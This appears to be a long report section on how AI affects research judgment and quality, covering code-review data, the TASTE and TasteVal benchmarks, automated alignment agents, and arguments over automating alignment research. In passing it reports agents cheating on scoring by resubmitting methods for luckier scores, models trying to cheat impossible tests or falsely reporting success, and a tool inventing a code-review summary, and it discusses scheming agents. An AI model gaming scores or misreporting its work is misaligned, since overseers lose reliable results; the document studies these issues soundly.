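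The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if reviewers had been letting through many more bad changes. In the two weeks after submitting an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature. He et al. take both findings as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The data cover nearly 200,000 changes made in ordinary work, so they help balance experiments in which errors were unusually common.

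Quality seems to have held up even though people examined a smaller share of the code. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% of changes to 84%. Because the total number of changes roughly tripled, these percentages imply the following for every 100 changes in early 2025:

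| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | about 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | about 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | about 99 |

People therefore did more reviewing in total, but the number of changes that no colleague looked at grew about ninefold. AI-authored changes were about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month, and they received slightly more comments.

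The steady rate of reversals could mean that the automated reviewers caught what people no longer did, that the missing human reviews had never caught much, or that people were noticing fewer of the errors. Developers reverse a change only after someone has found a problem with it, and only if undoing it is easier than repairing it. They may keep code that is slow, insecure or hard to maintain for years. He et al. warn that counting reversals and quick fixes misses defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

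AI also makes repairs easier, so developers may now patch faulty changes that they would once have reversed. The number of bug fixes per developer grew by an estimated factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all changes. The researchers couldn't tell whether these fixes were for old bugs or new ones because they had no records of when each bug first appeared. The number of reversals per developer also rose, by a factor of 1.4, but the percentage of changes reversed doesn't show this because the total number of changes grew faster.

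Reversals would reveal even less about research code. A customer who can't log in will complain, so someone will probably trace the fault. A scoring script that counts refusals as honest answers still produces a score, which may be the one the researchers hoped for. Many of the cancers that radiologists missed in the Swedish screening trial were later diagnosed as interval cancers, but a wrong result in a paper may never be discovered unless someone repeats the work.

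Studies of public code suggest that some of this work gets little review from other people. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most changes people made with AI in open-source projects closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis gave weight to individual contributors.

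The big difference was among people who run fleets of agents. In early 2024, before such agents were in use, other people formally reviewed only about half of these contributors' changes, and the rate has since fallen below 30%. Some of these contributors may read their agents' code carefully themselves, which would not count as formal review.

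## Judging alignment research: people and models compared

Before a team runs an experiment, someone has to decide that it is worth running. A poor choice can waste months even if every later step goes well. A researcher could ask a model to assess a proposal, but whether that would improve her decision depends on how good the model's judgment is and how good hers is without help.

### How often researchers agree

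*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well people and models judge alignment research. The study started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Using these as a guide, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 new proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. One question was how to anticipate attacks by a scheming model on weaknesses that the existing safety tests had never probed.

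Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each set of three proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Reading and discussion together took about ten minutes per proposal.

Before the discussions, researchers from different pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, hardly better than a coin flip. Discussion alone didn't help, since overall agreement afterwards was 49%. Agreement rose to 68% when researchers reported strong confidence after a discussion, but those cases made up only 65 of the 353 comparisons. In the rest, one researcher's preference barely predicted another's.

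Recordings of the discussions help explain why. In 23% of the disagreements, the researchers had different expectations about how AI systems behave, such as how widely a technique would work. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. In others, one researcher had misread the proposal (17%) or didn't know about earlier work (9%), or both found the text confusing (6%). A model might help with these last three problems, about a third of the total, by pointing to the misread passage or the missing paper, even if it were no good at choosing between proposals.

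For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that one researcher had judged with strong confidence after discussion and scored at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. They estimate that other researchers agree with these answers 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs that another researcher had scored in full.

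The 77% therefore applies to unusually clear cases. The last two proposals on a team's shortlist will often be much harder to tell apart.

### Agreeing and being right

The answers in TASTE record what researchers preferred. Nobody checked them against results, which would have meant carrying out the projects.

Agreement can understate how often people are right. Suppose each researcher picks the better proposal with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the chance of agreement is

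*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Setting this equal to 77% gives a *p* of about 87%. Under the same assumption, a model that agreed with the researchers 60% of the time would be correct about 64% of the time.

Shared errors have the opposite effect. If two researchers both overestimate a fashionable technique, they will agree on the wrong proposal. In the extreme case, a group could agree 77% of the time while picking the better proposal no more often than chance. All ten researchers came from one fellowship programme, MATS, and one research centre, Constellation, so they may well have shared some assumptions. A model would lose points for choosing differently from them, even if its choice was right.

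A model could also score well by learning what these particular people like. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of the researchers' preferences, the models' explanations often relied on shortcuts such as which techniques a researcher favoured.

### The models' scores

Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested, agreeing with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. The lowest score was about 41%. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, and the best of 19 independent guessers would score about 60% on average. The top score alone is therefore weak evidence that any model had the relevant skill.

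Fable 5's improvement when it reasoned for longer is better evidence. Its score rose from 48% at the lowest effort setting to 60% at the highest, and from 46% to 58% when it rated proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both formats.

Fable 5 did better when the two proposals answered different research questions, choosing the researchers' favourite in 69% of those 74 pairs. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about four of the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. The models focused on how well each proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of the proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

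Baig and colleagues also tested several models released after Fable 5, including Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, and none of them scored higher. Fable 5 was the only model to score above the range expected from guessing, and it did so narrowly.

Readers of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong questioned whether the comparison was fair. One pointed out that the researchers agreed more often than chance only after discussing the proposals, whereas each model worked alone. A co-author replied that a capable reasoning model should be able to get at least as much from its thinking time as people get from a staged discussion, but accepted that it might be fairer to say models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked. Another reader thought that ten minutes per proposal was too little for people, and that the model needed more time and a web search.

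### Research with quick feedback

A different test, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), scores models by what their experiments achieve. It defines experimental taste as the ability to design good experiments for a given problem and draw the right conclusions from them. Its eight tasks include choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts.

The model under test describes an experiment, and a second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The first model then designs the next experiment. This separates research judgment from coding ability. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip.

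The 24 human experts had the same budget and the same AI coder, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed about 17 hours of experiments to match an expert's 40. It also cost about a thirtieth as much. Fable 5.1 scored 1.7 (interval 0.8 to 3.8), so it may be no more efficient than the baseline.

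Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, so they now reach an expert's level much faster. Their lead in final scores has grown more slowly, with their scores relative to the experts' doubling about every 15 months.

These results are compatible with the poor scores on TASTE. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models a problem and a score to improve, and chose tasks with quick feedback, so a model could test an idea within hours and try another if it failed. On TASTE, models had to choose between two projects that nobody had started. TasteVal also covers only part of a researcher's job. More broadly, Owen (2026) concludes from early evidence in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that AI cannot yet automate AI research and development.

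### Agents against 28 researchers

The strongest evidence that AI can do useful alignment research also comes from problems whose solutions can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations.

Three to five public tests measured each fault. The score for a test was the share of the possible improvement that a training method achieved:

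(*new score* − *old score*) / (1 − *old score*).

A method that raised a model from 60% to 80% would score 0.5, because it closed half the gap to a perfect result. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores across the tests, which falls to zero if any test shows no improvement. This made it hard to succeed by improving on one test and neglecting the others.

Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours and could see each other's findings. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and wrote a short paper describing it. After another AI had checked the code, the agents trained the small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result, and methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

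For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for follow-up worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When another AI tried to provoke the faults in conversation, these methods reduced them in almost every comparison.

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten faults. The researchers averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, and each had published on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented and scored. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the faults, no human idea both improved the score and preserved the model's abilities, so the human ideas were easy to beat. On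 the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to overtake the best human idea.

The comparison favored the agents. The researchers had to submit a method without seeing how it performed, while the agents could test one, learn from the result and try again. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 attempts, compared with about four human ideas per fault. If the agents produced methods at a steady rate over 48 hours, they had made about 20 attempts by the time they passed the best human idea. A single idea from a researcher may still have been better than one from an agent.

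Picking the best of many attempts also exaggerates its quality. Suppose all 150 methods were equally good, but random variation typically moved each score by two percentage points. The best would still score about five points above the average.

A fairer comparison would let the researchers test and revise their methods too. But the agents are useful partly because they can iterate, and they are cheap. Chen and colleagues estimated that an agent costs about $4 an hour, and they paid the researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 6.4 hours each cost about $130, excluding chips, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

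Chen and colleagues also tested whether human guidance helped the agents. They started each of 30 runs from one of the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups ended with similar scores. The guided agents could abandon the human idea after a fair trial, and both groups had read the same survey of published work. The result therefore suggests that a researcher's opening suggestion adds little to what the agents can find in the literature, most of which people wrote. In a single run on sycophancy, removing the literature survey cut the score from 29.4% to 20.7%.

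People had already made some of the most important choices, including which faults to study and which tests to trust. When the agents worked towards only one test, their methods did not carry over to others. A researcher who chose a single poor test would see the score rise, but the model would be no safer in other situations.

Chen and colleagues also found agents cheating on the scoring in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those cases, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, much as Claude Mythos Preview had recorded its luckiest timing as a new best. None of the 39 became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more determined to avoid detection could cheat more successfully.

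### Choosing what to work on

Outside alignment, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared research proposals written by models with papers that people published between January and August 2026. Agents searched papers published up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of AI research, including code generation and automated research.

The human baseline was how closely the 2026 papers resembled one another. On average, the models reached about 26% of that level for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas. They came closer to the human papers on problems and motivations than on methods and research plans. Most of the gap remained even with up to 17 times as many agents.

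A proposal unlike anything people have published might be an opportunity they missed, so a low match doesn't prove bad taste. To check, Zhong and colleagues asked experts to rate proposals and papers without telling them which were which. The proposals came closest to the papers on presentation and were furthest behind on expected success. Proposals with no human counterpart were rated lowest, so most of them were probably weaker ideas rather than missed opportunities.

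This supports TASTE's finding that models are poor judges of untested research, but the comparison put the models at a disadvantage in two ways. Someone who published in August could have drawn on work from earlier in 2026, which the agents could not see. The six models also included lightweight ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so these results aren't directly comparable with Opus 5.5's on TasteVal.

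The studies differ on where models fall short. In IdeaTaste, models handled problems better than methods. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions. The difference may be partly because copying a field's choice of problems is easier than improving on it. Published papers often list open problems, so a model can find a popular one without assessing whether it matters.

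Models may also approve too many research ideas. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,099 real research proposals to test whether models can identify viable methods before anyone spends money on them. According to Zhong and colleagues' summary, the models rated unsound ideas as sound. A researcher who used such a model to filter proposals would still have to find most of the bad ones herself.

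Across these studies, models do well when they can try something, see a score and try again, but poorly when they have to judge a project's worth in advance. The choice of model doesn't seem to explain this, since Claude Opus 4.8 ran the agents that beat the researchers' ideas but did not clearly beat chance on TASTE. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) proposes that AI take on the tasks with a score to improve, while people decide which scores are worth improving. That leaves people with the tasks that lack clear criteria, and the researchers in TASTE often disagreed on those too.

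### Deferring to a weaker adviser

Suppose a researcher judges 100 pairs of proposals like those in TASTE. She is right on 77 and her AI adviser is right on 60, where "right" means matching the benchmark's answer. If their errors are independent, the results divide as follows.

| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher right | 46 | 31 |
| Researcher wrong | 14 | 9 |

The researcher and the adviser disagree on 45 pairs. If she always defers, she corrects 14 errors but gives up 31 right answers, so her accuracy falls by 17 points to 60%. If she defers on half of the disagreements without being able to tell good advice from bad, she loses about 8.5 points. Under the earlier estimates that she would really pick the better proposal 87% of the time and the adviser 64%, full deference would lower her accuracy by 23 points.

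When the researcher and the adviser disagree, she is right about 2.2 times as often as the adviser. She therefore gains from the advice only if she accepts good advice at more than 2.2 times the rate at which she accepts bad advice. None of these studies measured whether alignment researchers can do that. The fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' experiment accepted more than half of the wrong verdicts that came with an explanation.

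The adviser could also help her decide which pairs to recheck. She is right on 83% of the pairs where they agree and 69% of those where they disagree, so the 45 disagreements contain 14 of her 23 errors. If rechecking those pairs corrected half of the 14 errors and made one in ten of her right answers wrong, her accuracy would rise from 77% to about 81%.

That benefit depends on the independence assumption, but the loss from deferring every time does not. A researcher and a model may make the same mistakes if they have learned from the same papers. In the worst case, the model is wrong on all 23 pairs that the researcher gets wrong and on 17 others. It then agrees with her on all her mistakes, and they disagree only on the 17 pairs that she gets right. Taking a second look at those pairs could only make her less accurate.

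## Safety assessments built from AI-written research

A company deciding whether to release a new model usually needs a *safety assessment*, which combines many pieces of research into an overall estimate of how likely the model is to be dangerous. AI agents already produce some of that research, and a leading proposal for making far more capable systems safe is to let agents produce most of it.

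In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this plan could end in disaster even if no agent tries to sabotage it. All four researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

### How an honest mistake could reach the assessment

The plan proceeds one generation of agents at a time. Developers first establish that today's agents aren't *scheming*, which means pursuing a hidden objective. Those agents and human researchers then study the next generation and estimate the probability that it isn't scheming. If the probability is high enough, the developers deploy the new agents, which help to assess the generation after that. People hand over more of the work each time, so an error in one assessment could result in a dangerous system helping with the next.

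Bowkis and colleagues are concerned about research that looks convincing but contains errors that nobody intended or noticed. They set aside the possibilities that the plan fails because agents sabotage the research or because nobody finds a way to make the next generation safe.

Whether people catch such errors depends partly on the kind of task. *Crisp tasks*, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. *Fuzzy tasks* lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though it is hard to write a rule for doing so. A *hard-to-supervise* fuzzy task is one where human judgement is systematically flawed, so asking more people may only produce more votes for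 the same wrong answer.

Safety assessments depend on several tasks of this last kind. Because researchers can't test a possibly dangerous system where it could do serious harm, they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave, and then judge how much the results reveal about the real system. They also have to combine results that share methods and assumptions. Finally, they have to decide which lines of research to pursue, a choice the researchers in TASTE often disagreed about.

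Even tasks that look well defined require judgement. An agent whose job is to provoke bad behaviour in a model has to choose which behaviours to look for and what situations to create. It then has to interpret ambiguous transcripts and decide what to report. A person who checks only that the code ran correctly would miss a poor choice at any of these points.

Other sciences have made large errors of judgement and recovered. Most physicists in the 19th century believed that light travelled through an invisible substance, the aether. They gave it up after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. That delay did little harm, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't always wait for its errors to come to light, because researchers may discover that an assessment was over-optimistic only when a dangerous system is deployed.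 This argument applies mainly to future systems that could do irreversible harm. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, so researchers can still learn from some of their mistakes.

### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human research also contains unnoticed errors, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to think that errors in AI-written research will be harder to find.

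One reason errors in AI-written research may be harder to catch is that training on human ratings tends to leave the mistakes that raters don't notice. This claim rests mostly on reasoning, because the experiment by Wen and colleagues that seemed to demonstrate it is in serious doubt. Human researchers also write to please reviewers, so the claim is only that models do this more. Researchers could test it by collecting work with known errors from versions of a model before and after training on ratings, then asking reviewers to find the errors. If reviewers caught as large a share of the errors in the later version's work as in the earlier version's, this reason would not hold.

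Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, in places where no reviewer would look. In one invented example, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", and the model under examination learns from the name that it is being tested. Models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so the same information could leak in ways that are much harder to see. Bowkis and colleagues have no figures on how common such mistakes are. Strange mistakes can also be easy to find, like the quotation that Lee's AI tools invented. They would not be much of a problem if reviewers caught the same share of errors in agents' studies as in similar studies by people, without knowing which were which.

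The errors of different agents may be *correlated*, meaning that if one agent gets something wrong, the others are more likely to get it wrong too. Copies of a model share the same training, and agents trained with the same automatic scoring system will tend to share its faults. These are good reasons to expect some correlation, and the AI reviewers in Litvak's test did share blind spots. But human researchers also learn from the same papers and follow the same fashions, so they may share blind spots too. Researchers could compare the two directly by giving people and agents the same problems, with known answers, and counting how often two people or two agents make the same mistake. If two people did so as often as two agents, using AI would not make errors more correlated.

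The fourth reason is the volume of research, which may outgrow human review, as code output did at the company that He and colleagues studied. There is less evidence that hurried reviewers will miss a larger share of the errors. Agents can also do some of the checking, so checking may grow along with research. A team could test whether reviewers miss a larger share by planting errors at a constant rate in its ordinary review queue as the volume grew. If reviewers, with whatever help they had, kept catching the same share, volume alone would not be making errors harder to spot.

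People may be unable to follow the arguments for the safety of a far more capable AI system. Those arguments might use concepts with no human equivalent, or rules of thumb that an AI has learned from more data than anyone could read. This is a prediction about systems that don't exist yet, so no present result can confirm it. It would be wrong if researchers found safety arguments for such systems that people could check step by step. Computer-checked proofs offer a partial workaround, because a person can trust a verified proof without understanding it, but someone would still have to judge whether the theorem captures what people mean by "safe".

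Researchers can already study a milder version of this last problem by asking non-experts to judge work in a field where experts know the right answers, as Recchia and colleagues did. Bowkis and colleagues propose using the same method to test better forms of help.

They also suggest a contest in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI assistance. *Agenda reflection testing automated alignment* discusses an earlier proposal for a blinded test, in which AI safety researchers would receive faulty research or a faulty model to see whether they caught the flaws. Both designs would produce the missing numbers. But deliberately hidden errors may differ from accidental ones, so the scores would not settle how well researchers catch accidental errors. It would be useful to also test researchers on finished projects whose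 mistakes were discovered only later, provided that the models had not seen the corrections in training.

### Ten favourable papers

An assessment can be badly wrong even if every paper in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next generation of agents isn't scheming. All ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, so an error in that theory could affect them all.

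Suppose a paper comes out favourable with probability 0.8 if the system is safe and 0.4 if it is dangerous. Before reading any papers, the developers consider the two equally likely. Each favourable paper then halves the odds of danger, because 0.4 / 0.8 is one half. If the ten papers are independent, the odds of danger after reading them are

(0.4 / 0.8)¹⁰ = 1 / 1,024,

which is a probability of about 0.1%.

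Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is false, and that if it is, every paper comes out favourable with probability 0.8 whether the system is safe or not. A safe system still produces ten favourable papers with probability 0.8¹⁰. For a dangerous system, the probability is

0.8 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.8¹⁰.

Dividing this by 0.8¹⁰ gives the new odds of danger:

0.8 × (1 / 1,024) + 0.2 ≈ 0.201.

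That is a probability of 0.201 / 1.201, or about 17%. Developers who treated the papers as independent would underestimate the danger by a factor of about 170.

| Favourable papers | Chance of danger if independent | Chance of danger if a shared theory may be false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 3 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 3% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 17% |

The first few papers reduce the risk in both columns. After that, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the theory is false. Further papers that rely on the theory provide no evidence about whether it is, so ninety more would leave the chance of danger at 17%. One favourable paper that did not depend on the theory would cut that chance to about 9%. A test of the theory that reduced the chance of its being false from 20% to 5% would cut the chance of danger to about 5%.

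Stating each paper's uncertainty correctly doesn't solve the problem. A careful author would allow for the 20% chance that the theory is false and conclude that one favourable paper multiplies the odds of danger by 0.6 rather than 0.5. That is right for one paper, but a developer who multiplied ten such results together would get a 0.6% chance of danger, still far below 17%.

In practice, nobody would know the 20% figure, and the connections between papers would be harder to see than one shared theory. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them appear connected when compared alone. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new generation of agents learned to influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become wrong at once.

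Safety engineers in other fields face similar problems, and some have proposed *Bayesian belief networks*, diagrams that record how the probability of each claim depends on other claims. These networks help only with connections that someone has thought to include. Developers could instead ask an agent to pick out a few decisive papers, which would be easier to combine, but the assessment would then depend on which papers the agent chose.

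Bowkis and colleagues suggest another approach, called *compactification*. An agent would run a small number of new studies designed to capture what a large collection of papers had found. A second agent would see only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the originals, and the accuracy of its predictions would be the score. People could then read the new studies properly. But if all the originals rested on a false theory, the second agent might predict their conclusions accurately from new studies that rested on the same theory, so a high score would not show that the theory was true.

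The same arithmetic applies to ten papers written by people. AI makes matters worse only if it makes the papers more likely to share a hidden fault.

### Shared tools and narrower questions

AI assistance might influence what alignment researchers choose to study. If agents are good at some kinds of experiment and poor at others, a researcher who sticks to the kinds they do poorly will look slow beside her colleagues. Over time, the field may drift towards whatever agents do well. Agents may also have slight, unnoticed preferences among methods or interpretations. Since most of the field uses the same few models, these preferences would push researchers in the same direction. If models handle the hardest questions in alignment badly, researchers could publish more and more while paying those questions less attention.

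This is only a possibility, and the pressure could also work the other way. A model that has read widely may suggest a method from a field the researcher has never studied. But if it suggests the same method to everyone, the field's ideas become less varied even as each researcher's become more so. An experiment could test this by having researchers propose projects, letting a randomly chosen half consult a model first, and comparing the variety of the two sets of proposals. Meanwhile, funders could set aside some money for work that models do poorly.

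Narrowing would do the most harm if the whole field were asking the wrong question. A reader makes a comparison with aviation in a forum discussion of the Security Institute paper (both are titled *Automated alignment is harder than you think*). Aircraft were flying into the ground even though their autopilots met their specifications, so engineers who checked only for that could not find the fault. Researchers from outside engineering had to introduce ideas such as *mode confusion*, in which a pilot misunderstands what the autopilot is doing. Similarly, AI agents that are very good at answering an existing question might never suggest replacing it.

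In at least one account of something like this in AI safety, a researcher attended a meeting where academics were supposed to brainstorm ideas for a grant proposal. The lead author opened with ten ideas from ChatGPT, and the group spent the day developing those instead. By the end, the document was almost identical to the model's first answer. The project won funding, although the researcher considered the ideas about six years out of date and too American for a European project, and said other teams had already carried them out.

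The researcher has since argued that people should do their own brainstorming and core writing, though models may be acceptable for searching, analysing data and correcting grammar. The reasons include several kinds of harm the researcher has seen in colleagues, such as weaker writing and a habit of consulting a chatbot before answering a simple question. These are one person's observations, without a comparison group. Nobody knows what ideas the academics would have had by themselves, and the funder may have backed the ideas either because they were better than the researcher thought or because its reviewers didn't notice how stale they were.

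*LLM-generated text is not testimony* objects to AI writing for a different reason. It argues that readers care about the thinking that produced the words, and that as of 2025 a model's text had no such thinking behind it. It concludes that people should not share a model's text as though someone had written it.

That objection seems too strong for claims that readers can check directly. A computer-verified proof is equally good whoever wrote it. The objection has more force for safety assessments, because they contain many statements readers must take on trust. "We read 200 transcripts and found no sign of deception" is evidence only if someone read the transcripts. A model can write that sentence even if nobody read them, much as one of Lee's tools made up the summary of a code review.

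### Keeping some researchers away from models

A more drastic precaution is for some researchers to avoid language models altogether. In a published conversation with Gabriel Alfour, the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, thinks it would be best if "some people refuse to engage with LLMs", in case the models spread mistaken ideas among their users (Alfour and davidad, in *Dialogue*). davidad also refers to earlier posts, from late 2024, that discouraged people from drawing conclusions from long conversations with models.

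davidad did not follow this advice. In the dialogue, davidad describes becoming much more optimistic about alignment, on the view that recent models have grasped what it means to be good and that this makes the problem far easier. davidad's confidence in the underlying idea, first held long before language models existed, had returned over the previous year through talking to models about it. davidad also says that staying away from them would have been the better choice for protecting personal judgement alone, but that understanding them mattered more.

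Alfour argues that people adapt to whatever they spend time with, whether or not they believe it. They pick up its associations and tastes, and start to imagine how it would respond to their ideas. Alfour thinks this happens to people however intelligent they are, so it is dangerous to spend long periods with a source that isn't grounded in fact. davidad agrees that people adapt this way, but replies that models also adapt to their users, and much faster.

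An outsider can't tell from this exchange whether the conversations gave davidad good evidence or were merely persuasive. Either would feel like learning something. davidad says existing tests don't measure the relevant quality well and that an experienced user can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours. If so, anyone checking the conclusion would have to expose themselves to the same influence. Researchers who had avoided such conversations could at least judge the written arguments without that influence.

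Such a group would work more slowly and know less about the systems it was trying to make safe. Its members would also absorb some of the models' ideas through colleagues and papers that models had helped to write. Volunteers would probably have distrusted AI already, so any difference between their views and other researchers' might have existed from the start. They may also share a background, as the researchers in TASTE did, so avoiding models wouldn't by itself make them independent of one another.

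A less demanding version would ask researchers to write down their priorities, or their verdict on a paper, before consulting a model. This would take very little time, but it would not protect anyone whose unaided opinions had already shifted after years of using models, the possibility that worries davidad and Alfour.

### The case for relying on AI

Avoiding AI carries risks too. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) argues that AI may soon do most of the work of making AI more capable, and that safety research will fall behind if it still depends on a small number of comparatively slow people. Carlsmith therefore wants to build agents that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, and that could then do much of the remaining work. Building them should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence directly, because a safe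 superintelligence would itself be such an agent.

Carlsmith accepts that people must be able to evaluate the agents' work, and divides research into three kinds by how people would evaluate it.

- Some research aims to improve a number. The agents at Anthropic that reduced ten measurable faults in small models were doing work of this kind.
- Much of the rest resembles ordinary science. People have to interpret the results, but each interpretation makes predictions that further experiments can test.
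- In *conceptual* research, such as identifying new threats or planning an overall strategy, people can do little except think and argue.

Carlsmith is optimistic about automating the first two kinds because people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. Their record on conceptual questions is much worse. But agents that could do experimental work well could run many experiments on the methods people use to check AI, including ways of examining what happens inside a model. Better checks would make it safer to automate conceptual research. Other industries will also want to automate work that is hard to evaluate, so companies should have strong commercial reasons to find ways to evaluate it, although Carlsmith warns that their solutions may arrive too late.

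People also judge research by who produced it, and that is harder with AI. A scientist usually has good reason to believe that a colleague is trying to get the right answer, but less reason to believe this of a model. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* proposes addressing this by rewarding agents for seeking the truth on questions that are easy to grade, in the hope that they will also do so on harder ones. It acknowledges that the habit might not carry over and that human graders might pass on their own biases. Bowkis and colleagues add that nobody can confirm the habit has carried over without some way of grading the hard questions.

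The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Carlsmith agrees that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, since someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues agree that agents may help solve the alignment problem. They differ mainly on how much hard-to-supervise judgement developers need before they can check it well. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that the first expert-level agents will require mostly experimental work, leaving people a manageable amount of conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues think that even routine experimental work contains judgement calls, which accumulate in the assessment.

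If Carlsmith is right about the shortage of time, researchers also have reason to make models better at safety work in particular. An AI safety researcher who tried using models for this work in 2024 found that they were useful for programming but produced bland agreement when asked about alignment theory. Tools like that speed up AI development more than safety work. The researcher suggested pairing safety researchers with engineers, who would use the researchers' detailed corrections to adapt models to their needs. The goal would be a model that asks questions and helps people develop their own ideas, instead of one that takes a request and returns a finished report. Models have improved greatly since then, but their low scores on TASTE suggest that they still lag in judging which alignment research is worth doing.

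AI-written research also has to be compared with the research people would produce instead. Psychologists have failed to reproduce many published findings in their field, and reviewers at a leading conference missed the bugs in Wen and colleagues' code. Even if AI errors are harder to spot, fewer may remain after review if agents make fewer to begin with. Suppose people's papers contain 20 errors and reviewers catch ten, while agents' papers contain ten and reviewers catch only three. Ten errors then remain in people's papers and seven in agents' papers.

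The argument of Bowkis and colleagues therefore depends on both how many errors agents make and how many get past reviewers. On the first point, they cite tests in which models were given impossible programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. But those figures describe what two older models did when they had no honest way to succeed, so they don't measure how often agents make mistakes in ordinary research.

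The ten-paper example suggests how people could still contribute. With a 20% chance of a shared fault, favourable papers from agents would not bring the chance of danger much below 17%, however many there were. If papers from people were independent, two favourable ones would leave the chance of danger at 20%, and three would bring it down to 11%. Combining the three human papers with the ten AI papers would reduce it to about 2.4% if the two sets had no fault in common.

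## How far the clinical evidence carries over to alignment research

Medicine has the most careful measurements of how AI affects people's judgment, but doctors and alignment researchers do different work. A radiologist looks at one kind of image and picks a rating from a short list, while an alignment researcher may spend a day on a paper before deciding whether its main result is real. Whether a clinical finding applies to alignment researchers depends on what caused the effect.

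| Case | When people learn the truth | Who judges first | AI compared with the person | What the AI provides | Is the AI ever absent? | Performance measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | Soon after a recall; often by the next screening for a missed cancer | AI for scores, reader for marks | Older software weaker; little direct evidence on newer software | Marks, scores or ratings | Yes, in comparison readings | Assisted, with an unaided baseline |
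| Diagnosis with a chatbot | Known in advance for test cases | Either | Usually better on test cases | A diagnosis with reasons | Yes, when doctors don't ask | Assisted, with an unaided baseline |
| Colonoscopy | Soon for growths found; years later or never for those missed | Both at once | Not compared directly | Boxes on live video | Yes, on some days | Assisted, and unaided after use |
| Programming | At once for crashes; late or never for subtle faults | Usually the AI | Varies by task | Code and explanations | Rarely at work | Unaided after use in experiments; opinions at Anthropic |
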